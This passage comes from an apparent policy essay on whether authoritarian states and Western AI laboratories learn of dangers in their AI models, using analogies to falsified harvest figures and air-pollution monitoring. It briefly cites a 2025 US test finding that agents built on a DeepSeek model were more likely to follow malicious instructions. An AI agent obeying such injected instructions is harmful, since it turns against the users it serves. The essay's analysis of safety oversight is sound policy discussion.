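The essay is about rulers who rely on AI and doesn't address whether they hear that an AI system is dangerous. Extending it to safety reports is a further but reasonable step, since subordinates who hide bad harvests may also hide bad test results. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper, suggests why the problem might grow over time. In its model, repression makes losing power worse for a dictator, who therefore comes to value loyalty over competence and makes more mistakes.

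Companies can create the same pressures. A laboratory racing its competitors can reward a successful launch as generously as a ministry rewards a fulfilled plan, and accounting fraud was more common at firms whose executives depended heavily on performance pay. This weakens any claim that Western laboratories are naturally honest. Their main advantage is that more people can contradict them. For example, OpenAI's dismissed researchers could publish their letter, and a news agency could report it the same day.

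A powerful central government can also take its own measurements, as Beijing did with automatic air monitors. It could order every laboratory to hand over its models for testing, which might be quicker than passing a law in a divided democracy. The AI Plus plan calls for better risk monitoring and warning systems. But Beijing took years to set up independent measurement of air pollution, and a government has to want accurate results. Leaders who have promised to win an AI race may have staked too much on success to examine reports of it closely, as Khrushchev had with Ryazan's meat figures.

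Claims about AI models are also easier to check than harvest figures, because investigators can copy a model and test it again, whereas grain gets eaten. In 2025 a US government centre tested DeepSeek's models without China's cooperation, since anyone could download them. It found that agents built on one of them were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The centre had a national interest in criticising a Chinese rival, but others could repeat its tests. Chinese leaders can also read what foreign testers publish, much as Yang's censorship model benefited from uncensored posts.

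Authoritarian leaders are therefore unlikely to learn much later than others about dangers in models anyone can download. They are more likely to learn late about a danger in a secret model at one of their own laboratories, where the only people who can test for it may be those whose careers depend on the result. A Western company's unreleased models carry a similar risk, though outside testers and employees who can go to the press reduce it somewhat.
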